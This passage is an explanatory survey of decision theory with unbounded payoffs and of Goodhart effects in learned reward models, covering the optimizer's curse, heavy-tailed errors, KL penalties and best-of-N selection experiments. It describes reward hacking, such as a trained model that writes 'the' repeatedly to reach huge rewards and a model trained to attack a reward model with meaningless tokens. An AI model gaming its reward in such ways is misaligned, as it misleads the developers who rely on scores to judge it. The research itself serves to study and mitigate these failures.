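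Trials can't establish a limit on an option's payoff, so the agent has to get one from another source, such as a contract that caps its losses or a physical fact about how much the option can produce.

### Lin's two tickets

Good's theorem, which supports testing in ordinary cases, can fail when payoffs are unbounded, even if the test is free and completely accurate. Russell and Isaacs illustrate this with a story about Lin, who values every extra dollar equally. She owns ticket A, which entitles her to one St Petersburg gamble. A stranger offers her $100 and ticket B, which is for a separate gamble of the same kind, in exchange for ticket A. A return ride to the stranger's house costs $50, so Lin goes, expecting to end up with an equally good ticket and an extra $50.

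On the doorstep, Lin learns that ticket B's coin first landed heads on the fourth flip, which makes the ticket worth $16. The exchange would now give her $116. She values ticket A, which is still unplayed, above any finite sum, so she keeps it and goes home $50 poorer. She would have done the same after any other result, because ticket B can pay only a finite amount, so staying at home was certain to be better.

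Lin can avoid this loss by predicting what she will do at the door, but she then loses money in a different case. Suppose the stranger will come to her unless she pays $50 to cancel the meeting. At the meeting, he will tell her what ticket A has paid, then offer her ticket B, still unplayed, in exchange for ticket A and $100. Lin knows she will accept the exchange no matter what ticket A has paid, so the meeting will leave her with ticket B and $100 less. She now thinks this is worse than having ticket A and $50 less, so she pays to cancel. But she could have attended the meeting, refused the exchange, and kept ticket A and her $50.

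Neither problem arises if the prizes have an upper limit. If both games stopped after 1,000 flips, an unplayed ticket would be worth $1,000 to Lin. At the stranger's door, she would accept the exchange if ticket B had paid at least $1,024. The chance of that is only 1 in 512, but the prizes would then be so large that the trip would be worth about $939 on average, after the cost of the ride. In the unlimited game she never makes the exchange, so the trip is worth nothing.

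Russell and Isaacs trace Lin's mistakes to her violation of what they call the *Countable Sure Thing Principle*. Suppose an agent divides all the possibilities into separate cases, each with a positive probability. If option B is at least as good as option A given each case, the principle requires B to be at least as good overall. If B is also better given at least one case, it must be better overall. The principle extends Leonard Savage's original, which covers only finitely many cases, to infinite lists of cases.

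Lin would prefer ticket B whatever the result of ticket A turned out to be, and she would prefer ticket A whatever the result of ticket B turned out to be. If she obeyed the principle, she would have to consider each ticket better than the other.

An agent that maximises bounded expected utility always obeys the principle. If the cases are E₁, E₂, E₃ and so on, the expected utility of an option A is

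EU(A) = P(E₁) × EU(A given E₁) + P(E₂) × EU(A given E₂) + …

With bounded utility, this total is finite even if the list is infinite. If B's term is at least as large as A's in every case and larger in one, B's total is larger. With Lin's tickets, both totals are infinite, so a larger term doesn't make B's total larger.

A bound is not strictly necessary for obeying the principle. Russell and Isaacs describe Maggie, who prefers whichever option gives her the better chance of visiting an aquarium and considers her chance of visiting a park only to break ties. No ordinary utility function can represent these preferences, because she values the aquarium infinitely more than the park, but she never violates the principle. An agent who obeys it cannot have an endless series of options that are each at least twice as good as the last, measured from a fixed starting point. Years of life provide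 such a series for anyone who values each additional year equally.

Even complete knowledge of a gamble's probabilities may not settle what it is worth. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, in *When coherent preferences may not preserve indifference between equivalent random variables*, consider three versions of the St Petersburg gamble. Z pays the usual prize. X₁ pays twice that prize if an extra coin lands heads and 2 if it lands tails, and X₂ swaps heads and tails. Each pays 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, and so on. But the payoffs of X₁ and X₂ always add up to twice Z's payoff plus 2, so an agent with coherent prices can't be indifferent among all three. An agent that tested each gamble forever and learned its exact distribution would still have to prefer one to another.

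### The unopened envelope

The two-envelope paradox shows how learning what one option pays can make another look better. Russell and Isaacs cite a version that the philosopher John Broome discussed in 1995. In this version, someone puts money into two envelopes, one with twice as much as the other, and gives the agent an envelope at random.

| Amounts in the envelopes | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1/3 |
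| 2 and 4 | 2/9 |
| 4 and 8 | 4/27 |
| 8 and 16 | 8/81 |
| Each later pair | 2/3 of the one before |

Suppose the agent opens its envelope and finds 4. The other envelope must contain 2 or 8. The pair with 2 and 4 was originally 1.5 times as likely as the pair with 4 and 8, so the other envelope contains 2 with probability 0.6 and 8 with probability 0.4. Its expected value is

0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4

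The expected amount in the other envelope is 1.1 times what the agent has found. The ratio is the same for every possible amount above 1, and if the agent finds 1, the other envelope certainly contains 2. So an agent that maximises expected payoff will always want to swap envelopes after opening one, and will pay a small fee to do so. Yet it had no reason to prefer either envelope beforehand, and it would also have wanted to swap if it had opened the other one.

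If the series of pairs ended, an agent that found the largest amount would know that the other envelope held only half as much. On average, the loss from exchanging in this rare case would exactly cancel the gain from exchanging in all the others. Without a largest amount, the expected content of each envelope is infinite, and no amount gives the agent a reason to stop exchanging. Verifying an option then counts against it, because an untested rival always has a higher expected value than the amount the agent has found.

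### When learning never stops paying

Unlimited payoffs can also make it impossible to finish learning, even when every test has a finite expected value. *Exploration Unbound* (Arumugam, Xu and Van Roy, 2024) describes a student learning the digits of π from a teacher. Each day, the student recites a sequence of digits. The teacher pays him if all are correct and charges a penalty if any is wrong, and both amounts grow with the length of the sequence. The student can recite only the digits he knows or add a guess at the next one.

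If the rewards have a limit, there is a best policy that depends only on what the student knows. Suppose that under this policy he repeats the known digits today. He learns nothing by repeating them, so he will know the same things tomorrow and should keep repeating them forever.

The argument can fail if rewards have no limit. Arumugam and colleagues analyse a model with random whole numbers instead of digits. In one version, a correct sequence of length k earns 2ᵏ, a wrong one loses 2ᵏ⁻¹, and the student's best guess at the next number always has a 1/4 chance of being right. Let x be what he earns each day by repeating what he knows.

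| Choice today | Average result today | Average income on each later day if he then stops guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the known sequence | x | x |
| Guess one more number | −0.25x | 1.25x |

If he values each day's income 5% less than the previous day's, repeating the sequence forever is worth 20x. Guessing once more and then repeating is worth 23.5x. The comparison is the same whatever x is, so another guess is worthwhile however much he already knows.

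Arumugam and colleagues prove that a student's policy is not optimal if he ever stops guessing permanently. Guessing every day is not optimal either, because he never collects the income that his knowledge makes possible. They conjecture that the student should keep mixing guessing and repeating at a steady rate. They suggest that language models face a similar problem, because a better reply to a prompt may always exist, but a model that only experimented would mostly give users worse replies.

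A known deadline removes the difficulty. If the student values all days equally and knows which day is the last, he should guess until six days remain and then repeat what he knows. An agent with a fixed budget of tests can also work backwards from the end. But the designer determines how much the agent tests by setting the deadline or budget, and an agent with a later deadline should guess for longer.

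### Replies on behalf of unbounded utility

One reply is that agents should make a plan and keep to it, which philosophers call *resolute choice*. Lin could decide before leaving home to exchange her ticket whatever her phone shows. She would then have ticket B and $50, which she preferred to ticket A at the start. Russell and Isaacs regard this as giving up, because decision theory would then guide only one special decision and none of Lin's later ones.

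This objection is weaker for a computer program, whose designer can build in the commitment. But the program would still have to exchange ticket A for $116 when, by its own standards, ticket A was worth more. A commitment also doesn't determine when the student should stop guessing, just as it didn't determine when the dying person should stop trading with the devil.

Another reply is to reject any requirement that links choices made at different times. On this *time-slice* view, Lin on her doorstep and Lin at the stranger's door are like two players in a game. Each chooses sensibly, and no rule of rationality forbids their combined result. Russell and Isaacs answer that this reply would equally undermine the standard argument for Savage's finite principle, so it gives no special support to unbounded utility. They also think the argument can be about which plans Lin endorses now instead of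 what she will do later. Her case differs from cases where every plan is worse than some other plan, because she could have stayed at home.

Russell and Isaacs are not certain that their principle is right. They find nothing obviously wrong with a person who would give up a dollar for any positive probability of a longer life, provided that life is long enough. Such a person violates the principle, so either these preferences are irrational or the principle is false.

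The earlier reply, which restricts the agent to beliefs under which every option has a finite expected utility, does the most to solve the problem. It rules out Lin's tickets and removes the two-envelope paradox. If both envelopes have the same finite expected value, the unopened one can't always be worth more on average than what the agent finds in the other.

As before, such an agent must assign zero probability to real St Petersburg gambles. That is hard to justify because, as Seidenfeld and colleagues point out, constructing one requires only unlimited payoffs and a coin that can land tails any number of times.

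The restriction doesn't make testing conclusive either. Bahadur and Savage's theorem already assumes that every average is finite, so an agent with these beliefs could still run 1,000 successful trials and miss the loss that makes the option worse than the known one. To rule that out, the agent would need a limit on the size of losses or on how much rare losses can contribute to the average.

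## Whether a high learned score is evidence of high value

When an agent cannot determine an option's payoff by testing, it may have only a learned score to go on. A high score is usually some evidence of a high value. Its strength as evidence depends on how the agent picked out the option and how often the scoring model makes very large errors. If such errors are common enough, a score of 1,000,000 is weaker evidence of a high value than a score of 20.

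### The optimizer's curse

Suppose an agent can choose a known option worth 10 or one of 100 untested options, each actually worth 5. Its scores for the untested options are right on average, but each contains an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 20. The highest of the 100 scores will be about 55 on average, so the agent gives up 10 and gets 5. With only ten untested options, the highest score would average about 36, so scoring more options raises the agent's estimate of its choice without raising the payoff.

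Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They show that if an agent takes its estimates at face value and picks the option with the highest one, it should expect that option to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased. Selection causes the bias, because an option is more likely to be picked if its value was overestimated. The table shows the size of this bias when all the options have the same true value.

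| Options compared | Average overestimate of the top one, in standard deviations of the error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 30 | 2.04 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

The overestimate shrinks when the true values differ, because the option with the highest score is then often the best one. But it shrinks more slowly than the original article reported. In a correction to their own simulation, Smith and Winkler (2007) report that with three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the agent picks the best option 73% of the time and still overestimates the value of its choice by 0.54 on average, rather than the 0.22 they first published.

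If all the options have errors of the same kind, the one with the highest score is still the best guess among them. The optimizer's curse can lead to a worse choice when the agent compares that option with one it has measured more precisely, such as a known option. A reader of the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* illustrates this with ten boxes of coins. The first box holds 50 coins and is labeled correctly. The other nine hold 45 coins each, but each label is off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. When the reader generated these nine labels at random, the highest was 60, so an agent that trusted the labels would choose a box of 45 coins over the box of 50.

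### Correcting a score for its error

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each score with what the agent knew before it saw the score. Suppose the true values of options like this one follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The expected true value of an option with score s is then

m + (s − m) × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

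Suppose an untested option has a score of 60, the score's error has a standard deviation of 20, and the prior for the option's value has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 5. The corrected value is the score multiplied by 25/425 (about 0.059), which is about 3.5. The agent should keep the known option, which is worth 10, although there is still about a 9% chance that the untested option is worth more.

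The correction can also change the ranking of untested options. If another option scores 24 with an error standard deviation of 5, its corrected value is 12. That is higher than both the value of the known option and the corrected value of the option that scored 60.

An agent that corrects its scores this way doesn't need a separate adjustment for the number of options it compared. If the prior is right and the errors are independent, a score of 60 means an expected value of 3.5 whether the agent scored one option or a thousand.

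That depends on the prior, though. With a prior standard deviation of 50 instead of 5, the corrected value of the same score is about 52. The choice changes at a prior standard deviation of about 9. Some readers of the essay doubted that anyone would know which prior to use, and one objected that the method only replaces one set of estimates with another.

An agent can partly solve this problem by estimating the prior from the scores themselves, as a hierarchical Bayesian analysis does. The blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026) says that Smith and Winkler used this kind of analysis, and that a similar article published a year later did too. In the example, the scores would have a standard deviation of about 20.6. An agent that knows the error's standard deviation is 20 can work out that the true values have a standard deviation of 5. But if the agent believes the error's standard deviation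 is 18, it will attribute the rest of the spread to the true values and correct the score of 60 to about 14. Underestimating the error's standard deviation by 10% is therefore enough to make the agent choose the untested option. To measure the error, the agent has to find out the true values of some options.

The formula also assumes that the errors are normally distributed and do not depend on the true value. Assuming normality may do little harm for moderate scores, but it determines the result for extreme ones, because the formula multiplies every score by the same fraction. A score of 1,000,000 would be corrected to about 58,800, and the agent would take the untested option. Yet under the formula's own assumptions, even a score of 170 should occur less than once in a quadrillion options. An agent that sees a score of 1,000,000 should conclude that it has misjudged how large the errors,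 or the payoffs, can be.

### Why the tails decide

Suppose the error still has a standard deviation of 20 but follows a heavy-tailed distribution, Student's t with three degrees of freedom. Doubling the size of a large error then makes it only about eight times rarer. The true values are still normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 5.

| Score | Expected true value, normal error | Expected true value, heavy-tailed error |
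|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 60 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| 200 | 11.8 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 58.8 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | about 58,800 | 0.0001 |

A high enough score always justifies leaving the known option if errors are normal, but no score does if they are heavy-tailed. With heavy-tailed errors, the expected true value peaks at about 2.4, for scores near 25, and then falls back towards the average of 0.

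A high score can come from a high true value, a large error, or both. If value and error are normally distributed, extreme errors are so rare that a somewhat smaller error combined with a somewhat higher true value is far more likely, so both contribute to the score. If the error is heavy-tailed, an error of 1,000 is hardly rarer than one of 990, and a single enormous error can account for the whole score. The score then carries almost no information about the true value.

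Kwa and Thomas set out this argument in 2023 in an online essay, *When is Goodhart catastrophic*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The follow-up, *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, contains the proofs. Let V be the true value, X the error and V + X the score, and suppose the agent accepts only options that score at least t. As t rises, the expected true value returns to the average of all options if these conditions hold:

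1. V and X are independent, and V has a finite average.
2. X is *subexponential*, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. If two independent errors add up to a very large total, one of them almost certainly accounts for nearly all of it.
3. For some p above 1, tᵖ × P(V > t) / P(X > t) approaches 0.

The expected true value instead rises without limit if V and X are independent, V has a finite average but no upper limit, and P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) approaches 0 as t grows. Normal errors meet the last condition. Neither result covers exponential errors, because their ratio stays constant.

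The third condition in the list matters most for an agent with unbounded utility. When vast payoffs are rarer than vast errors, the chance that a score of t is genuine is roughly P(V > t) / P(X > t), and a genuine score is worth about t. So genuine scores add about t times that ratio to the expected value, and the third condition makes this product approach zero as t grows. Suppose instead that vast payoffs follow the same heavy-tailed pattern as vast errors but are a thousand times rarer at every size. A score of 1,000,000 then has about a 0.001 chance of being genuine, which adds about 1,000 to the option's expected value, and a higher score adds more. Even after correcting the score, the agent faces the same long shot as the untested option in the running example. If payoffs have a heavier tail than errors, almost every extreme score is genuine.

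In Kwa and Thomas's example, both the error and the true value have heavy tails. The error's density is proportional to e^(−2√|x|), and the true value's density falls off like e^(−v^0.8). Ignoring constant factors, an error of 100 is about 400 million times as likely as a true value of 100. As the agent raises its score threshold, the expected true value of the options that pass first rises, then falls back to the average.

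The decline can begin early, even when errors are usually small. In simulations by Kwa and colleagues, an agent drew up to 65,536 candidates and kept the one with the highest score. The true values had twice the standard deviation of the errors. When the errors were normally distributed, the chosen candidate's true value kept rising as the number of candidates grew. The simulations also paired two distributions of true value with three heavy-tailed distributions of error. In five of these six pairings, the chosen candidate's true value peaked somewhere between 100 and 1,000 candidates and then declined.

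### When the error depends on the value

If errors are independent of true values, selecting for high scores can be useless, but on average it never does worse than choosing at random. Some readers of the 2023 essay therefore objected to the word "catastrophic". Kwa and Thomas replied that they were alluding to "catastrophic forgetting", in which a model that learns a new task loses its skill at an old one. They added that returning to the average is bad enough when the average is that of a model nobody has yet trained to behave well.

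A more serious objection is that real errors aren't independent. One reader gives the example of an expert who judges research proposals well until one contains extremely skilful manipulation. That proposal gets a high rating because of the manipulation, which is also what makes it bad.

High scores can be poor evidence of high value when a scoring model's errors depend on the true value, even if those errors are light-tailed and average zero at every true value. Suppose true values are normal with a standard deviation of 1. The model adds a normal error with variance 4 to outcomes worth between −1 and 1, and scores all others perfectly. An outcome can then score 10 because it is truly worth 10, which is ten standard deviations out, or because it is worth at most 1 and gets an error of about 9 or more, which is far more likely. As the score threshold rises, the expected true value of outcomes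 above it approaches 0. If every outcome got the same kind of error, that expected value would rise without limit. Scoring excellent outcomes more accurately can therefore make extreme scores worse evidence of high value.

Choosing the option with the highest score can also do worse than choosing at random. For example, a disastrous option worth −100 might have a score that is 10,000 too high half the time and 10,000 too low otherwise, while the scores of all other options have only small errors. Every option's score is unbiased, but the agent chooses the disastrous option whenever its score is too high, which is half the time.

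### Penalties for leaving the base model

Developers who train a language model on a learned reward usually add a penalty to keep it close to the *base model* they started from. The hope is that the reward is accurate for outputs of the kind the base model produces. The usual measure of distance is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. If the trained model gives output x the probability P(x) and the base model gives it Q(x), then

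KL = Σ P(x) × log(P(x) / Q(x))

The divergence is 0 when the two models are identical. Training maximises the average reward minus β times the divergence, where β sets the strength of the penalty.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa and colleagues apply the argument about tails to this kind of training. They prove that if the base model's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite average, then for any reward M and any ε above 0, some model has an average reward above M and a divergence from the base model below ε.

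The proof constructs such a model by taking the outputs with rewards above some threshold t and raising their total probability to c/t. The average reward then rises by at least about c, however high t is. The divergence is roughly the new probability multiplied by the logarithm of the factor by which that probability grew. The table shows this for c = 10.

| Threshold t | New probability of a reward above t | Divergence if the original chance was 1/t³ | Divergence if the original chance was e^(−t) |
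|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With a heavy tail, the model can get the same gain in average reward at an ever smaller penalty by producing more extreme outputs more rarely. With an exponential tail, the penalty stays at about 10. If true value is light-tailed, a model that diverges very little from the base model must also have almost the same average true value, so it can get an enormous reward without being any more useful.

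The theorem proves that such models exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think an ordinary penalty is more likely to let both the reward and the divergence grow, but they show that training can go wrong in this way. They trained a small language model, Pythia 1B, with an artificial heavy-tailed error added to its reward, based on how often the word "the" appeared. During training, they adjusted the penalty to hold the divergence near a target. The model learned to write "the" over and over, and its rewards rose above a billion.

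By contrast, when the value and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and value has no upper limit, the expected true value of the best model rises without limit as developers weaken the penalty.

### What the tails of reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues then examined two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and had Starling score 16,000 texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, which uses the largest values in a sample to measure how heavy its tail is. The estimate should stabilize if the tail is heavy.

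The scores for Llama's texts looked roughly normal, as did the Pythia model's scores for random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens included one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail, but they were also consistent with a light one.

Random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best one scored about 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3 for Llama's texts, and Llama would almost certainly never write it. A model that produced this sequence 1% of the time would have a divergence of about 13 and gain only about 0.02 in average reward, whereas the theorem describes enormous gains with little divergence.

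This is fair evidence that ordinary outputs do not produce heavy-tailed scores in these two models. It is weaker evidence about errors, which the researchers couldn't observe directly, and no evidence about later reward models. The search also covered only a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. Even light tails don't guarantee safety. Earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues found that strong optimisation of a reward model lowers true performance, which Kwa and colleagues think happens because real errors depend on the true value.

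### Why best-of-N is less exposed

*Best-of-N* draws N candidate outputs from the base model and keeps the one with the highest score. No output can become more than N times as likely as it was in the base model, much as a quantilizer limits the increase to a factor of 1/q. In the first heavy-tailed row of the table above, the chance of a reward above 1,000 rises from one in a billion to one in a hundred. Best-of-100 could raise it to at most one in ten million.

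Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, turn this difference into a bound. They assume that scores are *sub-Weibull*, which means that for some constant K and some θ above 0, the chance of a score larger than t in size is at most

2 × e^(−(t/K)^θ)

A θ of 2 corresponds to a normal tail, a θ of 1 to an exponential tail, and a θ below 1 allows a heavy tail. Under this assumption, and a technical one about how outputs relate to their scores, the average score under best-of-N exceeds the base model's by at most an amount that grows like (log N)^(1/θ). With θ at 0.5, going from 100 candidates to 10,000 quadruples this term. Training with a KL penalty has no such limit, because a model can have an arbitrarily high average score at a small divergence from the base model.

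Zhang and colleagues get a similar limit for training by replacing KL with a *Rényi divergence* of order α above 1:

Rényi divergence = 1/(α − 1) × log Σ P(x) × (P(x) / Q(x))^(α − 1)

KL depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, while this measure depends on a power of that ratio. Making a rare output millions of times more likely therefore increases this measure much more than it increases KL.

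One experiment compared KL and Rényi penalties after raising a reward model's scores to the sixth, eighth or tenth power, which keeps the ranking but makes the tail heavy. With a KL penalty, ratings from a stronger reward model first rose and then collapsed during training. With Rényi penalties, they generally rose and levelled off. These ratings are also learned scores, so they are only indirect evidence of true value. Another experiment trained a model to attack a reward model with meaningless strings of tokens. The scores became heavy-tailed without being raised to a power, so a light tail on ordinary text may not last once training pushes a model towards the reward model's errors.

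The bounds do not cover tails that shrink like a power of t, including Student's t and the St Petersburg prizes. They also limit only how fast the *score* can grow, not how much true value the agent can lose. If errors are heavy-tailed and independent, the expected true value still returns to the average when N is large enough, however slowly the score rises.

### Whether bounding the score helps

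Bounding the score prevents an error from adding a million to an option's apparent value. A bounded reward can't have a heavy tail, so it also blocks the large gains in score that would otherwise incur little KL penalty, as Kwa and colleagues point out. But the designer has to bound each reward separately. If the bound applies only to the average reward, raising the average soon adds almost nothing to the training objective, and shrinking the divergence from the base model improves it more. With heavy-tailed errors, the true value then falls back to the base model's level.

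Bounding the scores may not change the choice of an agent that picks the highest one. If the agent replaces each score x with x/(x + 100), the order stays the same, so best-of-N selects the same candidate. Capping every score at 100 changes the choice only by creating ties. An option correctly scored at 200 and a worthless one scored at 1,000,000 both count as 100.

Bounding utility doesn't necessarily keep an agent from leaving the known option for a worse one either. With the same function, the known 10 has a utility of 0.09 and an untested option with a score of 1,000,000 has a utility of 0.9999. An agent that trusts the score takes the untested option, even if that option is worth only 5. Bounded utility helped earlier because the agent multiplied the large payoff by a probability of 0.001. A learned score often comes with no probability, so the agent treats a wrong score as a certain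 payoff.

The bound becomes useful once the agent also estimates how often such scores are wrong. Suppose it estimates a 0.001 chance that this score is correct and expects a payoff of 5 if it is wrong. With unbounded utility, the untested option has an expected utility of about 1,005, so the agent still takes it. With the bounded function, the option's expected utility is about 0.049, so the agent keeps the known option.

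Bounding the reward also causes a problem when real payoffs are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks. Its profits are the right measure of its success, and they are heavy-tailed because financial returns are. If its designer cuts off the reward at fixed limits, the agent has no incentive to keep a loss that reaches the limit from becoming ruinous.

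## Experiments with language models that choose by learned scores

Best-of-N, which keeps the highest-scoring of N replies from a language model, is a small version of the choice between a known and an untested option. An ordinary reply resembles the known option because developers can measure how often such replies are right, while the highest-scoring of several hundred resembles the untested option because it is often unlike the text the scoring model was trained on. Researchers can check the chosen reply afterwards, for example against the correct answer to a maths problem, to measure how much quality the agent lost by trusting the score.

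Experimenters can also control how extreme the chosen score is by changing N, the number of replies sampled. With 64 replies, the highest-scoring one falls in the top 1% of the model's usual scores nearly half the time. With 512, this happens more than 99% of the time. A scoring model that is accurate on almost all replies can therefore still lead to bad choices if its errors are among the highest scores.

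### A constructed example

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, works this out exactly for an invented model that can give only five replies, and does not use a real language model.

| Reply | Probability | True reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| C | 0.16 | 0.9 | 0.80 |
| D | 0.035 | 0.4 | 0.92 |
| E | 0.005 | 0.1 | 1.00 |

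The scores are nearly right for the three common replies and badly wrong for the two rare ones. Best-of-N returns a given reply with probability Fᴺ − Gᴺ, where F is the probability that a single draw scores no higher than that reply and G is the probability that the draw scores lower. This formula gives the following averages.

| N | Average score | Average true reward | Chance of returning C | Chance of returning E |
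|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 16% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 55% | 4% |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 7% | 27% |
| 512 | 0.99 | 0.12 | almost 0 | 92% |

The true reward peaks at N = 8 and then falls towards 0.10, the value of reply E. The average score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the score would see steady improvement.

The agent can instead draw many replies and pick one at random, with probability proportional to its score. The chance of returning E then rises only from 0.5% to 1.7%, and the average true reward is about 0.65. Drawing even more replies doesn't change these figures. This method does slightly worse than best-of-8, but the developer doesn't have to know that 8 is the right number.

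Wahi also considers a second scoring model, which gives its highest score, 0.90, to the worthless but common reply A. Best-of-2 then lowers the average true reward from 0.31 to 0.18, and larger values of N push it towards 0. Picking in proportion to the score lowers the average to 0.27. Staying close to the language model's usual replies limits the damage but doesn't prevent it, because the scoring model overrates a common reply.

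### When caution helped

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, study how well any rule can choose when the scores contain errors. They measure the scoring model's error as the average squared difference ε² between score and true reward on ordinary replies. They compare the rule with a better policy, and define the *coverage* coefficient C as the average, over that policy's replies, of how many times more likely each reply is than under the base model. For any rule, there is a case in which it falls short of the better policy by at least

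1/4 × √(C × ε²)

For example, suppose the better policy gives only replies that the base model gives 1% of the time, so C is 100. If ε² is 0.0001, the scores are typically wrong by only 0.01. But if the whole error falls on that 1% of replies, their scores are wrong by 0.1. The formula then gives a loss of at least 0.025, which extra sampling can't remove because it gives the agent more replies without making the scores more accurate.

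Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N can be as good as any rule if N is well chosen and the base model is reasonably likely to give every reply that the better policy would. Beyond some N, however, the true quality of the chosen replies can fall. Their alternative, *InferenceTimePessimism*, penalises departures from the base model using the chi-squared divergence, which, like the Rényi divergence discussed earlier, is large when a rare reply becomes much more likely. The agent draws replies and accepts each with a probability that rises with its score. Huang and colleagues prove that this rule comes as close to the better policy as the scores allow, up to a constant factor, and that drawing more replies doesn't make it worse.

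The experiments compared both rules on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, using several base models and the OASST reward model. Under best-of-N, accuracy first rose and then fell as N grew. Under the proposed rule, accuracy didn't fall, and the average score stopped rising beyond a certain N.

A developer can also penalise individual replies that look unfamiliar. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of a reply, using ordinary replies from the language model. The network predicts well on text like its training data and poorly on other text, so its prediction error measures how unfamiliar a reply is. The agent then picks the reply with the highest value of

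score − λ × prediction error

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers in reinforcement learning have long used the same kind of error as a bonus, to make agents explore. Here it discourages exploration.

Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct generated the replies, OASST scored them, and N ranged from 1 to 512. A reply counted as good only if its answer was correct. The tasks were GSM8K, MATH-500, which has harder maths problems, and BigBench-Hard, which has varied reasoning problems. The prediction network was trained only on replies to GSM8K problems.

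| Task | Rule | Best accuracy at any N | Accuracy at N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Score only | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| GSM8K | Familiarity only | 81.3% | 80.3% |
| GSM8K | Both | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | Score only | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| MATH-500 | Familiarity only | 13.6% | 11.9% |
| MATH-500 | Both | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | Score only | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| BigBench-Hard | Familiarity only | 22.9% | 22.1% |
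| BigBench-Hard | Both | 18.5% | 11.0% |

Caution helped on all three tasks. On the two harder ones, the agent did best when it ignored the score and picked the most familiar reply. The best penalty strength therefore depends on how reliable the scores are, which a developer can't learn without checking some answers.

Some of the gain may come from the form of the replies rather than their reasoning. In one example, a long, wrong reply had the highest score among 1,000 replies but did not give its final answer in the required format, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. For another problem, a short, correct reply in the right format rose from 976th to first. The method also depends on what the small network learns to predict. When Yu and colleagues trained it to match a random network instead of the reward model, accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 was at most 74.9%. Larger networks that predicted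 the reward model more accurately were slightly worse at choosing replies, apparently because they also predicted unfamiliar text well.

Yu and colleagues prove that their method beats best-of-N in a simplified model. Each reply is a list of numerical features drawn from a normal distribution, and its true reward is a weighted sum of a few familiar features. The learned reward weights those features correctly but also responds to unfamiliar ones, which have no effect on the true reward. Under some further conditions, the method's advantage over best-of-N grows at least in proportion to √(log N). Because unfamiliar features can never improve a reply in this model, the proof leaves out the most important case for an untested option, in which the option is excellent for a reason nobody has seen before.

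### When caution cost quality

A cautious rule can discard a genuinely excellent reply along with the false ones. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, compare rules that pick a reply at random after giving each a weight based on its score s, on a scale from 0 to 1:

weight = [1 + (α − 1) × s/λ]^(1/(α − 1))

As α approaches 1, the weight becomes e^(s/λ), which strongly favours high scores. When α is 2, the weight rises only linearly with the score. Hsu and colleagues use this case as their version of InferenceTimePessimism. Suppose one reply in 1,000 scores 1, the rest score 0.5, and λ is 0.1.

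| α | Weight of the top reply relative to the others | Chance that the agent picks it |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 1 | 148 | 13% |
| 1.1 | 18 | 1.7% |
| 1.5 | 2.9 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.2% |

Best-of-N would always pick the top-scoring reply. The most cautious rule almost never picks that reply, which means missing the best one if its score is right but avoiding a mistake if the score is wrong.

Hsu and colleagues therefore adjust α for each prompt. They look at how closely the highest scores cluster below 1, estimate this with a version of the Hill estimator, and call the result κ. They then set

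α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀)

where κ₀ is the median of κ across prompts. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if κ is large, but this isn't the usual meaning of the term. In their model, the chance of a score within u of the maximum is u^(1/κ). With κ at 10, about 93% of scores are above 0.5, and with κ at 0.1, only about 0.1% are. Their rule is cautious when many replies score near the top and bold when such scores are rare.

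The experiments used three language models of 2 to 7 billion parameters (Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3-3B and Mistral-7B) and four reward models of 1.4 to 8 billion. The tasks were GSM8K, competition maths, and multiple-choice questions in maths and chemistry. N ranged from 1 to 1,024, and correct answers again measured true quality. Accuracy under best-of-N typically rose and then fell. With α fixed at 2, accuracy held up but stopped improving early, even where the scores were still useful. The adaptive rule reached higher accuracy than the cautious one without the later drop seen under best-of-N.

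Yu and colleagues similarly argue that InferenceTimePessimism is too conservative because it treats all departures from the base model alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. They say it seldom beats best-of-N with a well-chosen N. A developer who can check enough answers to choose N well may therefore gain little from InferenceTimePessimism.

### How often best-of-N fails

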